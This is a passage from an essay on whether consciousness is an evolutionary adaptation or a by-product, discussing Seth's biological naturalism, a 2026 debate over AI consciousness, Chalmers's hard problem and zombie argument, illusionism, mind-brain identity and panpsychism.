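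Some researchers have called integrated information theory pseudoscience. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* reports that one of their complaints was about a grid of connected logic gates, which the theory counts as conscious even when they are inactive. This is hard to believe, but that does not make it untestable. The unfolding argument is a better reason to doubt that experiments could settle the matter.

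In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) add that the theory makes consciousness epiphenomenal. This seems too strong, because the loops in a real brain have effects, and removing them without adding billions of replacement neurons would change what the person does. But Herzog and colleagues also raise a problem that resembles the self-stultification objection. The unfolded twin would insist that its experience was unified, just as Tononi and Koch do, and it would be wrong. Descriptions of experience as unified are therefore a weak foundation for a theory that starts from them.

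### Living tissue

Seth thinks consciousness may depend on something beyond the brain's computation and wiring. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He does not think life must be based on carbon or that it involves any mysterious force.

Part of his case is that brains may do things that are not computations. In Turing's sense of computation, only the order of the steps matters. A computer could wait a year between two steps of a sum and still get the right answer, but a brain could not survive a year-long pause in its activity. Brains also depend on electrical fields that vary continuously and on chemicals that spread between cells. A digital computer can simulate these processes approximately, but a simulation of digestion does not digest anything. The right computation therefore might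 not be enough for consciousness, though it could still be enough if experience is more like arithmetic, which a machine really performs, than like digestion.

Seth's positive argument is about how the brain regulates the body. He thinks an animal's brain keeps body temperature, blood sugar and other conditions stable by predicting the state of the body and acting before anything goes badly wrong. In a passage quoted in *Only what is alive can be conscious*, he says that emotions, moods and even the basic feeling of being alive correspond to these predictions. Hunger, for example, would correspond to a prediction that the body is about to run short of energy. Philip Ball, in *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton but AI isn't conscious*, reports Seth's further point that it may be impossible to separate what a brain does from what it is. Unlike a program, which can move from one computer to another, a neuron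 has to keep itself alive while it sends signals.

Seth's account of what many feelings are about is plausible, but a by-product explanation has to be more precise than "living tissue", which includes kidneys and brains in dreamless sleep. Predicting the body's needs is a better candidate, since selection plainly favoured it. But people's bodies regulate blood pressure without their feeling it, so regulation alone does not seem to be enough. Seth would need to identify what distinguishes the regulation that people feel.

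If Seth is right, experience could be either a necessary by-product of the way living brains regulate bodies or an adaptation that helps with that regulation. He also allows that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some kinds of intelligence.

Stibel's 2026 theory is more definite. Kara-Yakoubian (2026) reports in *Consciousness may have evolved to solve a problem* that, according to Stibel, consciousness evolved specifically for biological self-preservation, a problem that intelligence alone could not solve. Today's AI systems are highly capable, but according to the theory they are not conscious because their survival is not at stake. Intelligence might not be enough because an animal that could work out how to escape from a fire but did not care whether it burned would soon die.

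However, the objection to Dawkins's suggestion about pain also applies to Stibel's theory. An unfelt signal could give survival the highest priority, much as a robot can return to its charger when its battery runs low. The theory therefore needs evidence that animals protect themselves better because they feel something.

### The 2026 exchange over intelligence and consciousness

In October 2026, Seth, Block and Tononi, who hold rather different views of consciousness, published *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* in *Nature*. According to a reply by the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming, *Unconscious by default?* (2026), they distinguish intelligence from consciousness, challenge computational functionalism, and appeal to theories that consciousness depends on what a system is made of. They conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious, however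 intelligent it is, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not.

The three authors can agree about present computers without agreeing about what makes brains conscious. Integrated information theory counts against consciousness in ordinary computer chips because of their causal structure, not because they are made of silicon. A silicon machine with the same physical connections as a brain could have a high Φ. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. The article's conclusion is therefore more secure for existing hardware than for everything engineers might build from silicon.

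Seth, Block and Tononi distinguish consciousness from intelligence, which they define very broadly as "doing, or performing functions". Fleming objects that anything psychologists can measure in a machine then counts as intelligence. If a machine could make information available to all its systems, judge its own accuracy and keep track of which events it had caused, these abilities would only be more evidence that it was intelligent, even though researchers associate them with consciousness in people. Fleming concludes that their article rules out AI consciousness by argument instead of by experiment.

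The objection also matters for evolution. If intelligence includes every useful ability by definition, the conclusion that consciousness contributes nothing and must be a by-product would come from that definition, not from any discovery about animals.

Fleming is right that a definition cannot establish this, but the distinction does not have to be used that way. Having lungs is different from being able to run a long way, but lungs help people run, and seeing an animal run a long way is some evidence that it has them. Similarly, judging one's own accuracy could be evidence of consciousness without being what consciousness is. The strength of that evidence would depend on whether the machine judges its accuracy in the way people do. The article's other two arguments also do not depend on the broad definition of intelligence.

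Fleming's other objection is harder to answer. He and the philosopher Nicholas Shea accept that planning or imagination might depend on biological details that scientists have overlooked. But they think it is arbitrary to suppose that consciousness depends on such details while those abilities don't. Defenders of biological naturalism could point out that machines already plan, whereas nobody has shown that any machine feels. But this difference exists partly because planning is much easier to test for.

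Fleming suspects that as scientists learn more about minds, including artificial ones, they will abandon the idea of a consciousness separate from everything a system does. He compares this idea to *élan vital*, the "vital spark" that some people in the nineteenth century thought living things must contain. Biologists no longer needed it once they had explained metabolism, heredity and growth. If Fleming is right, consciousness is a by-product only to the extent that the functions that make it up are by-products, and many of those functions, such as making information widely available, look like adaptations.

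## The hard problem as an objection

Fleming expects that once scientists have explained everything a mind does, there will be nothing left to explain about consciousness. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) argued that experience would still need explaining. He listed several "easy" problems, such as how people tell stimuli apart, focus their attention and report their mental states. He thought these might take a century or two to solve, but scientists know what a solution would look like, because they only have to find a mechanism that performs each function. To explain how people report pain, for example, they would trace how information about an injury reaches the parts of the brain that control speech. The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies these processes.

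Chalmers used genes to contrast the easy problems of consciousness with the hard problem. Biologists found out how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Anyone who complained that they hadn't explained why DNA is genetic would have misunderstood the word, because being genetic means doing these things. But someone who knows how the brain distinguishes red from green can still ask why red looks like anything without misunderstanding any word.

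David Chalmers also raised this objection against particular theories. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had suggested that consciousness depends on groups of neurons in the cortex firing together 35 to 75 times a second, which might be how the brain connects an object's colour with its shape. Chalmers argued that even if they were right about how the brain combines the two, they would still have to explain why combining them involves experience.

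The philosopher Joseph Levine had already named this difficulty the explanatory gap. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres. C-fibres are a type of nerve fibre that philosophers use to stand for whatever neural process pain turns out to be. The motion of molecules explains why heat makes the mercury in a thermometer expand, along with everything else we expect heat to do. The firing of C-fibres might explain why someone who steps on a pin pulls their foot away, but it does not explain why stepping on a pin hurts, and hurting is part of what we mean by pain.

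Levine thought the explanatory gap was in our understanding and could exist even if physicalism were true. He did not conclude that pain is something other than a neural process.

### The missing link

A by-product explanation must show how the selected trait leads to the by-product. Chemists can do this for the redness of blood by explaining why haemoglobin is red.

A builder who had never seen a spandrel could calculate its size from a drawing of the arch and its frame. If a semicircular arch 10 metres wide fits exactly inside a rectangular frame, the empty corner on each side has an area of 5² × (1 − π/4), or about 5.4 square metres. The sound of the heart is harder to calculate, but it can also be derived from the mechanism that produces it. When the valves shut, the blood and the walls of the heart vibrate, and the vibrations travel through the chest.

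Nobody can derive experience from a description of the brain. A scientist with a complete map of a man's brain might predict that he will cry out when he stubs his toe, but could not tell from the map alone that it hurts. If experience is a by-product of complex processing, biologists no longer have to find a function for it, but they still have to explain how it follows from the processing. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini suggest that a law may connect the two, but proposing a law doesn't explain how processing gives rise to experience.

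Some features of experience are easier to derive. Chalmers accepts that the way the visual system compares colours may explain why some colours look more alike than others. Such an account might explain why orange looks closer to red than to blue, but it assumes that colours look like something.

The missing link does not show that the by-product view is false. Biologists can have good evidence that one trait accompanies another before they know why. Darwin knew that white cats with blue eyes are often deaf, long before biologists discovered that the inner ear needs pigment cells related to those missing from the coat. Similarly, the effects of anaesthetics and brain injuries are excellent evidence that human experience depends on the brain. However, according to Chalmers, a complete description of a cat's brain would leave open whether the cat feels anything, whereas nobody thought this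 about its ear and its hearing.

Adaptationists have the same problem. Suppose a mutation changed some of a worm's nerve cells so that the worm felt pain, and the pain helped it learn to avoid danger. Selection would explain why the worm's descendants feel pain, but not why the change in nerve cells produced pain. Chalmers allows that experience may have an important function, but he thinks explaining the function would not be enough to explain the experience.

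Adaptationists also have to explain how the feeling changes what the animal does, but this gives them an effect to investigate. Chalmers concedes that explaining a function might lead to the insight that explains experience, though he does not think anyone can count on it. The hard problem is therefore an objection to both views and favours neither.

### The zombie argument

Many philosophers think the gap in our explanations reflects a gap in nature. Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, sets out the best-known argument for this, which runs roughly as follows:

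1. Zombies are conceivable. Even after careful thought, there is no contradiction in the idea of a being that is physically identical to a person but has no experience.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible, in the sense that there could have been a world that contained them.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. Therefore consciousness is not physical, and physicalism is false.

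Chalmers does not think zombies exist, and he thinks they probably could not exist under our laws of nature. The third premise depends on an idea from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If God could have created every particle in our universe without creating any experience, then God had more to do after making the particles, so experience must be something in addition to them.

Even if the zombie argument is sound, we can infer little from it about what happened in evolution. If the laws of nature guarantee that a brain like ours is conscious, no mutation could have produced a zombie with such a brain, and our ancestors never competed with one. The argument would show that physics alone does not provide the link between brains and experience, but it would not settle whether experience helped animals survive.

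Some philosophers reject the first premise because people can be wrong about what they can conceive. Someone might think they can imagine a cold flame that is physically identical to an ordinary one, until they learn that being hot is a matter of how molecules move. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, suggests that the same is true of zombies. He thinks that if we knew everything about our sensory states and how we detect and react to them, we could not clearly imagine a creature that had all of this but lacked an inner life like ours. This is a prediction, since nobody knows that much. Chalmers predicts that we could still imagine such a creature, because we would only have learned about more functions.

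Others reject the second premise, often by analogy with water. In 1700, people could conceive of water that contained no hydrogen, but if water is H₂O, there could never have been any such water. Zombies might likewise be conceivable but impossible. Chalmers replies that there could have been some other clear liquid in the lakes, and that this is what people in 1700 were conceiving of. He also thinks that someone who knew all the physical facts could work out that water is H₂O, but not that a given brain process is painful. To use this objection, physicalists therefore need to explain why experience is a special case.

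Russellian monists can reject the third premise. If they are right that matter has an inner nature that physicists do not describe, a zombie might share all the physical properties they do describe and differ from us only in this inner nature. The possibility of zombies would then show that physics describes matter incompletely, but not that experience is separate from matter.

### Illusionism

The most direct way to avoid the hard problem is to deny that experience exists in the sense that creates the problem. Frankish compares this to investigating people who seem to move objects by thought. Scientists could revise physics, look for a known force that explains the movement, or look for a trick. Illusionists take the third option. They say that people's sensory states have only ordinary physical properties, and that people mistake some of these properties for simple, indescribable feelings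 when they introspect. Graziano and Webb's attention schema theory is one account of how this might happen.

If illusionists are right, experience in this sense does not exist, so it is neither an adaptation nor a by-product. But one can still ask how the illusion evolved, and illusionists' comparisons suggest different answers. Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the machine even though there are no little folders inside it. If the illusion of experience is like that, it may be an adaptation. The philosopher Georges Rey compared our view of our own minds to a child's experience at a cinema. The child sees cartoon characters move because the visual system does not register each frame as a separate picture. Seeing motion in films did not help our ancestors survive, so if Rey's comparison holds, the illusion of experience is a by-product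 of limits on how well brains can monitor themselves.

Frankish finds the first possibility attractive. He describes Nicholas Humphrey's proposal that the brain puts on a kind of magic show for itself, which makes animals more interested in their own existence and more deeply engaged with their surroundings. This gives the illusion a possible function, whereas it is hard to see what a pure feeling could do. To establish that the illusion is an adaptation, Humphrey would also have to show that animals with it did better than similar animals without it.

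For most people, the main difficulty with illusionism is that a toothache seems about as certain as anything can be. Chalmers thinks illusionists deny the thing a theory of consciousness has to explain. In *Not Disillusioned*, a reply to his critics, Frankish (2016) answers that this begs the question. He agrees that there is something we call conscious experience, but says it is an open question whether it has the special qualities it seems to have.

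The word "illusion" can also be misleading. A man who hallucinates a spider is wrong about the spider, but he still has an experience of one. Illusionists cannot explain the illusion of experience in this way, because they would be relying on another experience. Frankish accepts this and says that the brain's descriptions of its own states must have no feel. Illusionists then have to explain how such descriptions make experience seem so vivid, which Frankish calls the illusion problem. Scientists know how to approach this problem, but nobody has solved it yet.

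Chalmers (2018) thinks everyone has to deal with a more general version of this problem. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, he asks why people think consciousness is hard to explain. People's statements about the hard problem are behaviour, so explaining them should be one of the easy problems.

If neuroscientists could explain why people believe they have conscious experiences without mentioning experience itself, one might conclude that there is no good reason to hold that belief. Similarly, a family's belief that its house has a ghost loses its support if draughts and loose floorboards fully explain why the family believes it.

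Chalmers replies that an explanation can leave something out without casting doubt on it. A physicist could explain why a woman believes there is a table in front of her by describing particles and light, without using the word "table". This gives her no reason to doubt that the table exists, because the particles are the table. The ghost is different because it plays no part in what happened to the family.

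By-product views can fall on either side of this comparison. If experience consists of the brain processes that produce people's beliefs about it, or helps cause those beliefs, it is like the table. If it merely accompanies those processes, it seems lucky that the beliefs are true. Epiphenomenalists also face this difficulty over reports of pain. Chalmers thinks a law connecting brains with experience might remove some of this luck, but admits that some discomfort remains. He is not an illusionist, although he says he would be one if he were a materialist.

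The philosopher Katalin Balog doubts that anyone can explain why we believe there is a hard problem without mentioning experience. In *Disillusioned*, she imagines yogis who can recognise certain states of their own brains directly, as we recognise pain, although these states do not feel like anything. The yogis would probably see no hard problem about these states. If so, direct access to our own brain states cannot fully explain why we see one about pain. This is a good objection to a theory that relies only on direct access. An illusionist can add that our brains describe some of their states as having simple qualities, such as redness, while the yogis' brains do not.

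### Identity and special concepts

Other physicalists accept that experience is real but identify it with a brain process, in which case no link between the two is missing. Table salt needs no link to sodium chloride because they are the same thing, whereas the sound of the heart is distinct from the closing of its valves, so something has to connect them.

The philosopher David Papineau thinks we keep asking what links pain to a brain process only because we cannot fully believe that the two are identical. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, he quotes Colin McGinn's question, "How can technicolour phenomenology arise from soggy grey matter?" The word "arise" suggests that one thing produces another. Anyone who thinks of pain and the firing of neurons as two things will want to know why they occur together.

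Many philosophers say instead that the gap exists because nobody can derive the identity from the physical facts. Papineau replies that people accept many other identities without deriving them. Nineteenth-century chemists did not deduce from physics that sodium chloride would be white and dissolve in water. They concluded that salt was sodium chloride because they found the two in the same places, with some of the same causes and effects. Nobody can deduce from physics that Cary Grant was Archie Leach either, but people who know they were the same man don't ask why they were always in the same place.

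Papineau still has to explain why mind-brain identities are so much harder to believe than these. He and other physicalists think the reason is that we have a special way of thinking about experience. Frank Jackson's example of Mary illustrates this. Mary is an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Knut Nordby, a real scientist, was in a similar position, as he studied colour vision but could not see colours. When Mary first sees something red, she seems to learn something. On the physicalist account, she gains a new way of thinking about a brain process she already knew about, rather than discovering a new kind of fact.

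In Balog's version of this idea, a thought about an experience can contain the experience, much as a quotation contains the word it mentions. A woman who thinks "this pain" while her tooth aches uses the ache as part of the thought. No description in a neuroscience textbook contains an ache, so the two ways of thinking about the pain have nothing in common, and she cannot reason from one to the other. Both could still be about the same process.

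Papineau adds that even imagining an experience produces a weak version of it. Closer to Truth's *Papineau's Mind-Brain Identity* explains that someone who considers whether seeing red is a certain brain state gets a trace of redness from the words "seeing red" but not from the name of the brain state. The two thoughts feel different, so the person concludes that they are about different things.

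This may be part of the reason, but it seems to predict too much. The first half of the statement "the taste of chocolate is Anna's favourite taste" brings a taste to mind and the second half does not, yet nobody finds the statement hard to believe. *Is the Mystery an Illusion?* makes the related criticism that Papineau's account predicts puzzlement in the wrong cases. In *Papineau's Conceptual Dualism and the Distinctness Intuition*, the epiphenomenalist William Robinson argues for a simpler explanation of why experiences seem distinct from brain processes, one that does not accuse people of bad reasoning and is compatible with the two really being distinct.

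According to Balog, Chalmers makes the more general objection that physicalists cannot describe these special concepts in a way that does everything they need. If having such a concept just means being able to think "this state", a physical theory can explain it, but it gives no one a reason to be puzzled. If it means being directly acquainted with a feeling, it would make people puzzled, but no physical theory can explain it. Balog replies that whether the concept can be explained depends on how we describe it. Neuroscientists could in principle explain it if we describe it in terms of neurons, but not if we describe it in terms of how it feels, as her theory predicts.

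Her reply shows that physicalism could be true even if the gap never closes, but not that it is true. To argue that it is true, Papineau relies mainly on the same premise as Kim, that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.

Chalmers also objects that identifying pain with a brain process would be unlike identifying water with H2O or genes with DNA. He thinks someone who knew enough physics could work out those identities, but the identity of pain with a brain process would be a basic fact that nothing else explains. Scientists normally call such a basic connection a law of nature, and laws connect different things. He accuses physicalists of calling this law an identity so that they can remain physicalists.

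If experience is identical to a brain process, there is no missing link between the two to explain. Whether experience is a by-product then depends on which process it is and whether selection favoured that process. Levine points out that identifying the process would be hard in practice. Suppose that pain in humans always occurs when C-fibres fire, and that explorers meet aliens who behave as if they are in pain when valves open in their hydraulic nervous systems. Pain might be identical to the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens feel none, or to something that the fibres and the valves have in common. All the evidence from humans fits both possibilities. Biologists face the same problem with octopuses, whose nervous systems are also very different from ours.

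### New laws of nature

In 1995, Chalmers proposed treating experience as a basic feature of the world. Nineteenth-century physicists had tried to explain electricity and magnetism mechanically. When this failed, they accepted electric charge as fundamental and looked for the laws that govern it. Chalmers thinks scientists should similarly look for laws that specify which physical processes produce which experiences. He calls his view naturalistic dualism because it adds to physics without contradicting it.

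This proposal fits the by-product view well. If selection favoured certain brains and the laws made those brains conscious, experience would be a necessary by-product. Chalmers also says that the new laws would not interfere with the laws of physics, which already seem complete. That makes it hard to see how experience could affect behaviour, so this version of the by-product view is very close to epiphenomenalism and has the same difficulties.

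The explanation would also be only as good as the law. We can explain the sound of the heart because the laws of acoustics are general and also apply to drums and slamming doors. A law that applied only to brains would do little more than restate the fact that brains are conscious. Levine has a similar worry. He accepts that nobody can derive the strength of gravity from anything deeper, because explanations have to stop somewhere. But he finds it odd that they should stop at something as complicated as a nervous system, since we can normally explain what complicated things do by looking at their parts.

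Chalmers agrees that fundamental laws should be simple. As a candidate law, he suggests that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential. A law this simple might explain much more, but it might also mean that a thermostat has some experience, since it processes information about the temperature. Anyone who wants to explain experience by a new law has to choose between a narrow law that explains little and a general one that implies many unexpected things are conscious.

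### Russellian monism and panpsychism

Russellian monists, named after the philosopher Bertrand Russell, think physics already leaves room for experience. Physicists describe an electron by its mass and charge, and they describe mass and charge by how things that have them behave. This leaves out the inner nature of those things. Panpsychist Russellian monists think this inner nature is a simple form of experience, while a more cautious version of the view holds that it is not experience but can make up experience when matter is organised in the right way.

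The philosopher Philip Goff defends the panpsychist version partly because he thinks it is the simplest hypothesis. The only matter whose inner nature we know directly is the matter in our own brains, and that involves experience, so he infers that the rest of matter is similar. However, this sample is very small and unusual, since it includes only the working brains of living humans.

According to panpsychism, as on the mind-dust theory, only rich and unified experience needs an evolutionary explanation. Panpsychists must explain how the simple experiences of particles combine to produce it, which James thought nobody had done. Balog thinks panpsychism might give the most intelligible picture of how mind and brain are related, but she also thinks this combination problem is unsolvable. If she is right, panpsychism replaces the explanatory gap between matter and experience with one between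 simple experiences and ours.

The view is attractive for the evolutionary question mainly because it gives experience a role in causing behaviour. Chalmers has some sympathy for this idea, and suggests that when a brain makes information available for action and speech, experience may be the underlying cause. The comparison with a hydraulic computer, which Block used for a different purpose, shows why this may not be enough to make experience an adaptation. The water turns the wheels, but an engineer who chose the machine for its calculations would have been equally happy with one that used oil. Similarly, selection would have favoured any brain that guided behaviour well, whatever its inner nature, so experience could have effects without having been selected for being experience.

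Frankish also objects that if experience can affect behaviour only because it is the inner nature of everything physical, then every physical cause involves experience, including the one that makes a stone roll downhill. He thinks this is a serious drawback, and he doubts that the view gives experience the kind of influence people want it to have.

In *Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel called for a bigger change. He argued that an adequate account of nature would have to show why conscious beings could be expected to appear. He suggested that, besides the laws of physics, there might be laws that favour the development of life and mind.

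Nagel was right that selection alone does not explain experience, but it does not explain why blood is red either. Biologists rely on chemistry for that, and nobody considers this a flaw in evolutionary theory. Nagel could answer that no science yet provides the corresponding explanation for experience. This is a good reason to look for a better theory of how brains and experience are related, but a much weaker reason to think that nature has a tendency to produce minds, because a theory that explained why certain brains are conscious could be combined with ordinary natural selection.

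### Whether a function would refute zombies

Biologists might hope to avoid this debate by finding out what experience does. Fitch and colleagues think a unique function of experience would refute what they call the zombie hunch. For example, if animals need to feel pain to learn to avoid the place where they got hurt, a zombie that shouts "Ouch!" but feels nothing will go back there, and this behaviour will distinguish it from an animal that feels pain.

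A zombie that lacked pain and had nothing in its place would behave differently from a conscious person. But the zombie in Chalmers's argument has all the same neurons as the conscious person, working in the same way. Suppose experiments showed that people learn from a single burn only if it hurts. Physicalists could say that the pain is one of the brain processes involved, so an exact physical copy would have it too and would not be a zombie. Epiphenomenalists could say that a brain process accompanying the pain caused the learning, and that the zombie also has this process. Dualists like Descartes could say that the pain is non-physical and changes what the neurons do. In that case an exact physical copy without the pain would soon behave differently, but physicalism would still be false.

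A proven function for experience itself would therefore refute epiphenomenalism, but not dualism in general.

Fitch and colleagues admit that supporters of the zombie argument could accuse them of begging the question. The thought experiment is meant to show that the idea of experience is independent of any facts about behaviour or the brain, but they begin by assuming that experience affects behaviour. They answer that accepting zombies would be "throwing in the towel too soon". They would rather ask what Dennett called the hard question, which is what happens after something becomes conscious. This is a sensible way to organise research, since scientists can study what follows a conscious experience without first solving the hard problem, but it does not answer the zombie argument.

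### The comparison with the life force

Fitch and colleagues also support their optimism with Fleming's comparison of consciousness to the *élan vital*, the life force that vitalists believed in. Dennett used the same comparison to suggest that a vitalist might have claimed that there was a "hard problem" of life, and would have been wrong.

Chalmers replies that vitalists doubted that physical processes could make an organism grow, heal and reproduce, so they proposed a vital force to do these jobs. Once biologists had found physical processes that did them, there was no reason to believe in the force. Chalmers, by contrast, does not doubt that neurons can do everything the brain does. He also points out that experience is one of the things a theory has to explain, rather than something proposed, like the vital force, to explain other things.

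In 1925, the philosopher C. D. Broad thought that mechanical processes could not explain life. He also thought that being alive just means behaving in certain ways, but he did not think this about being conscious. He claimed that even an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who knew everything about the atoms in ammonia could not predict what ammonia smells like.

The history of vitalism does support one of Fitch and colleagues' points. Intelligent people were confident that science could never explain life, so the same confidence about consciousness is not strong evidence. But biologists showed that Broad was wrong about life by finding mechanisms for the behaviour he thought they could not explain. Finding more mechanisms in the brain would not refute what he said about ammonia, because he did not claim that any mechanism was missing. To refute him, someone would have to derive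 the smell from the physical facts, or show that there is no smell of the kind he had in mind. If Papineau and Balog are right, the archangel might never be able to predict the smell, but Broad would still be wrong to conclude that smelling ammonia is more than a process in the brain.
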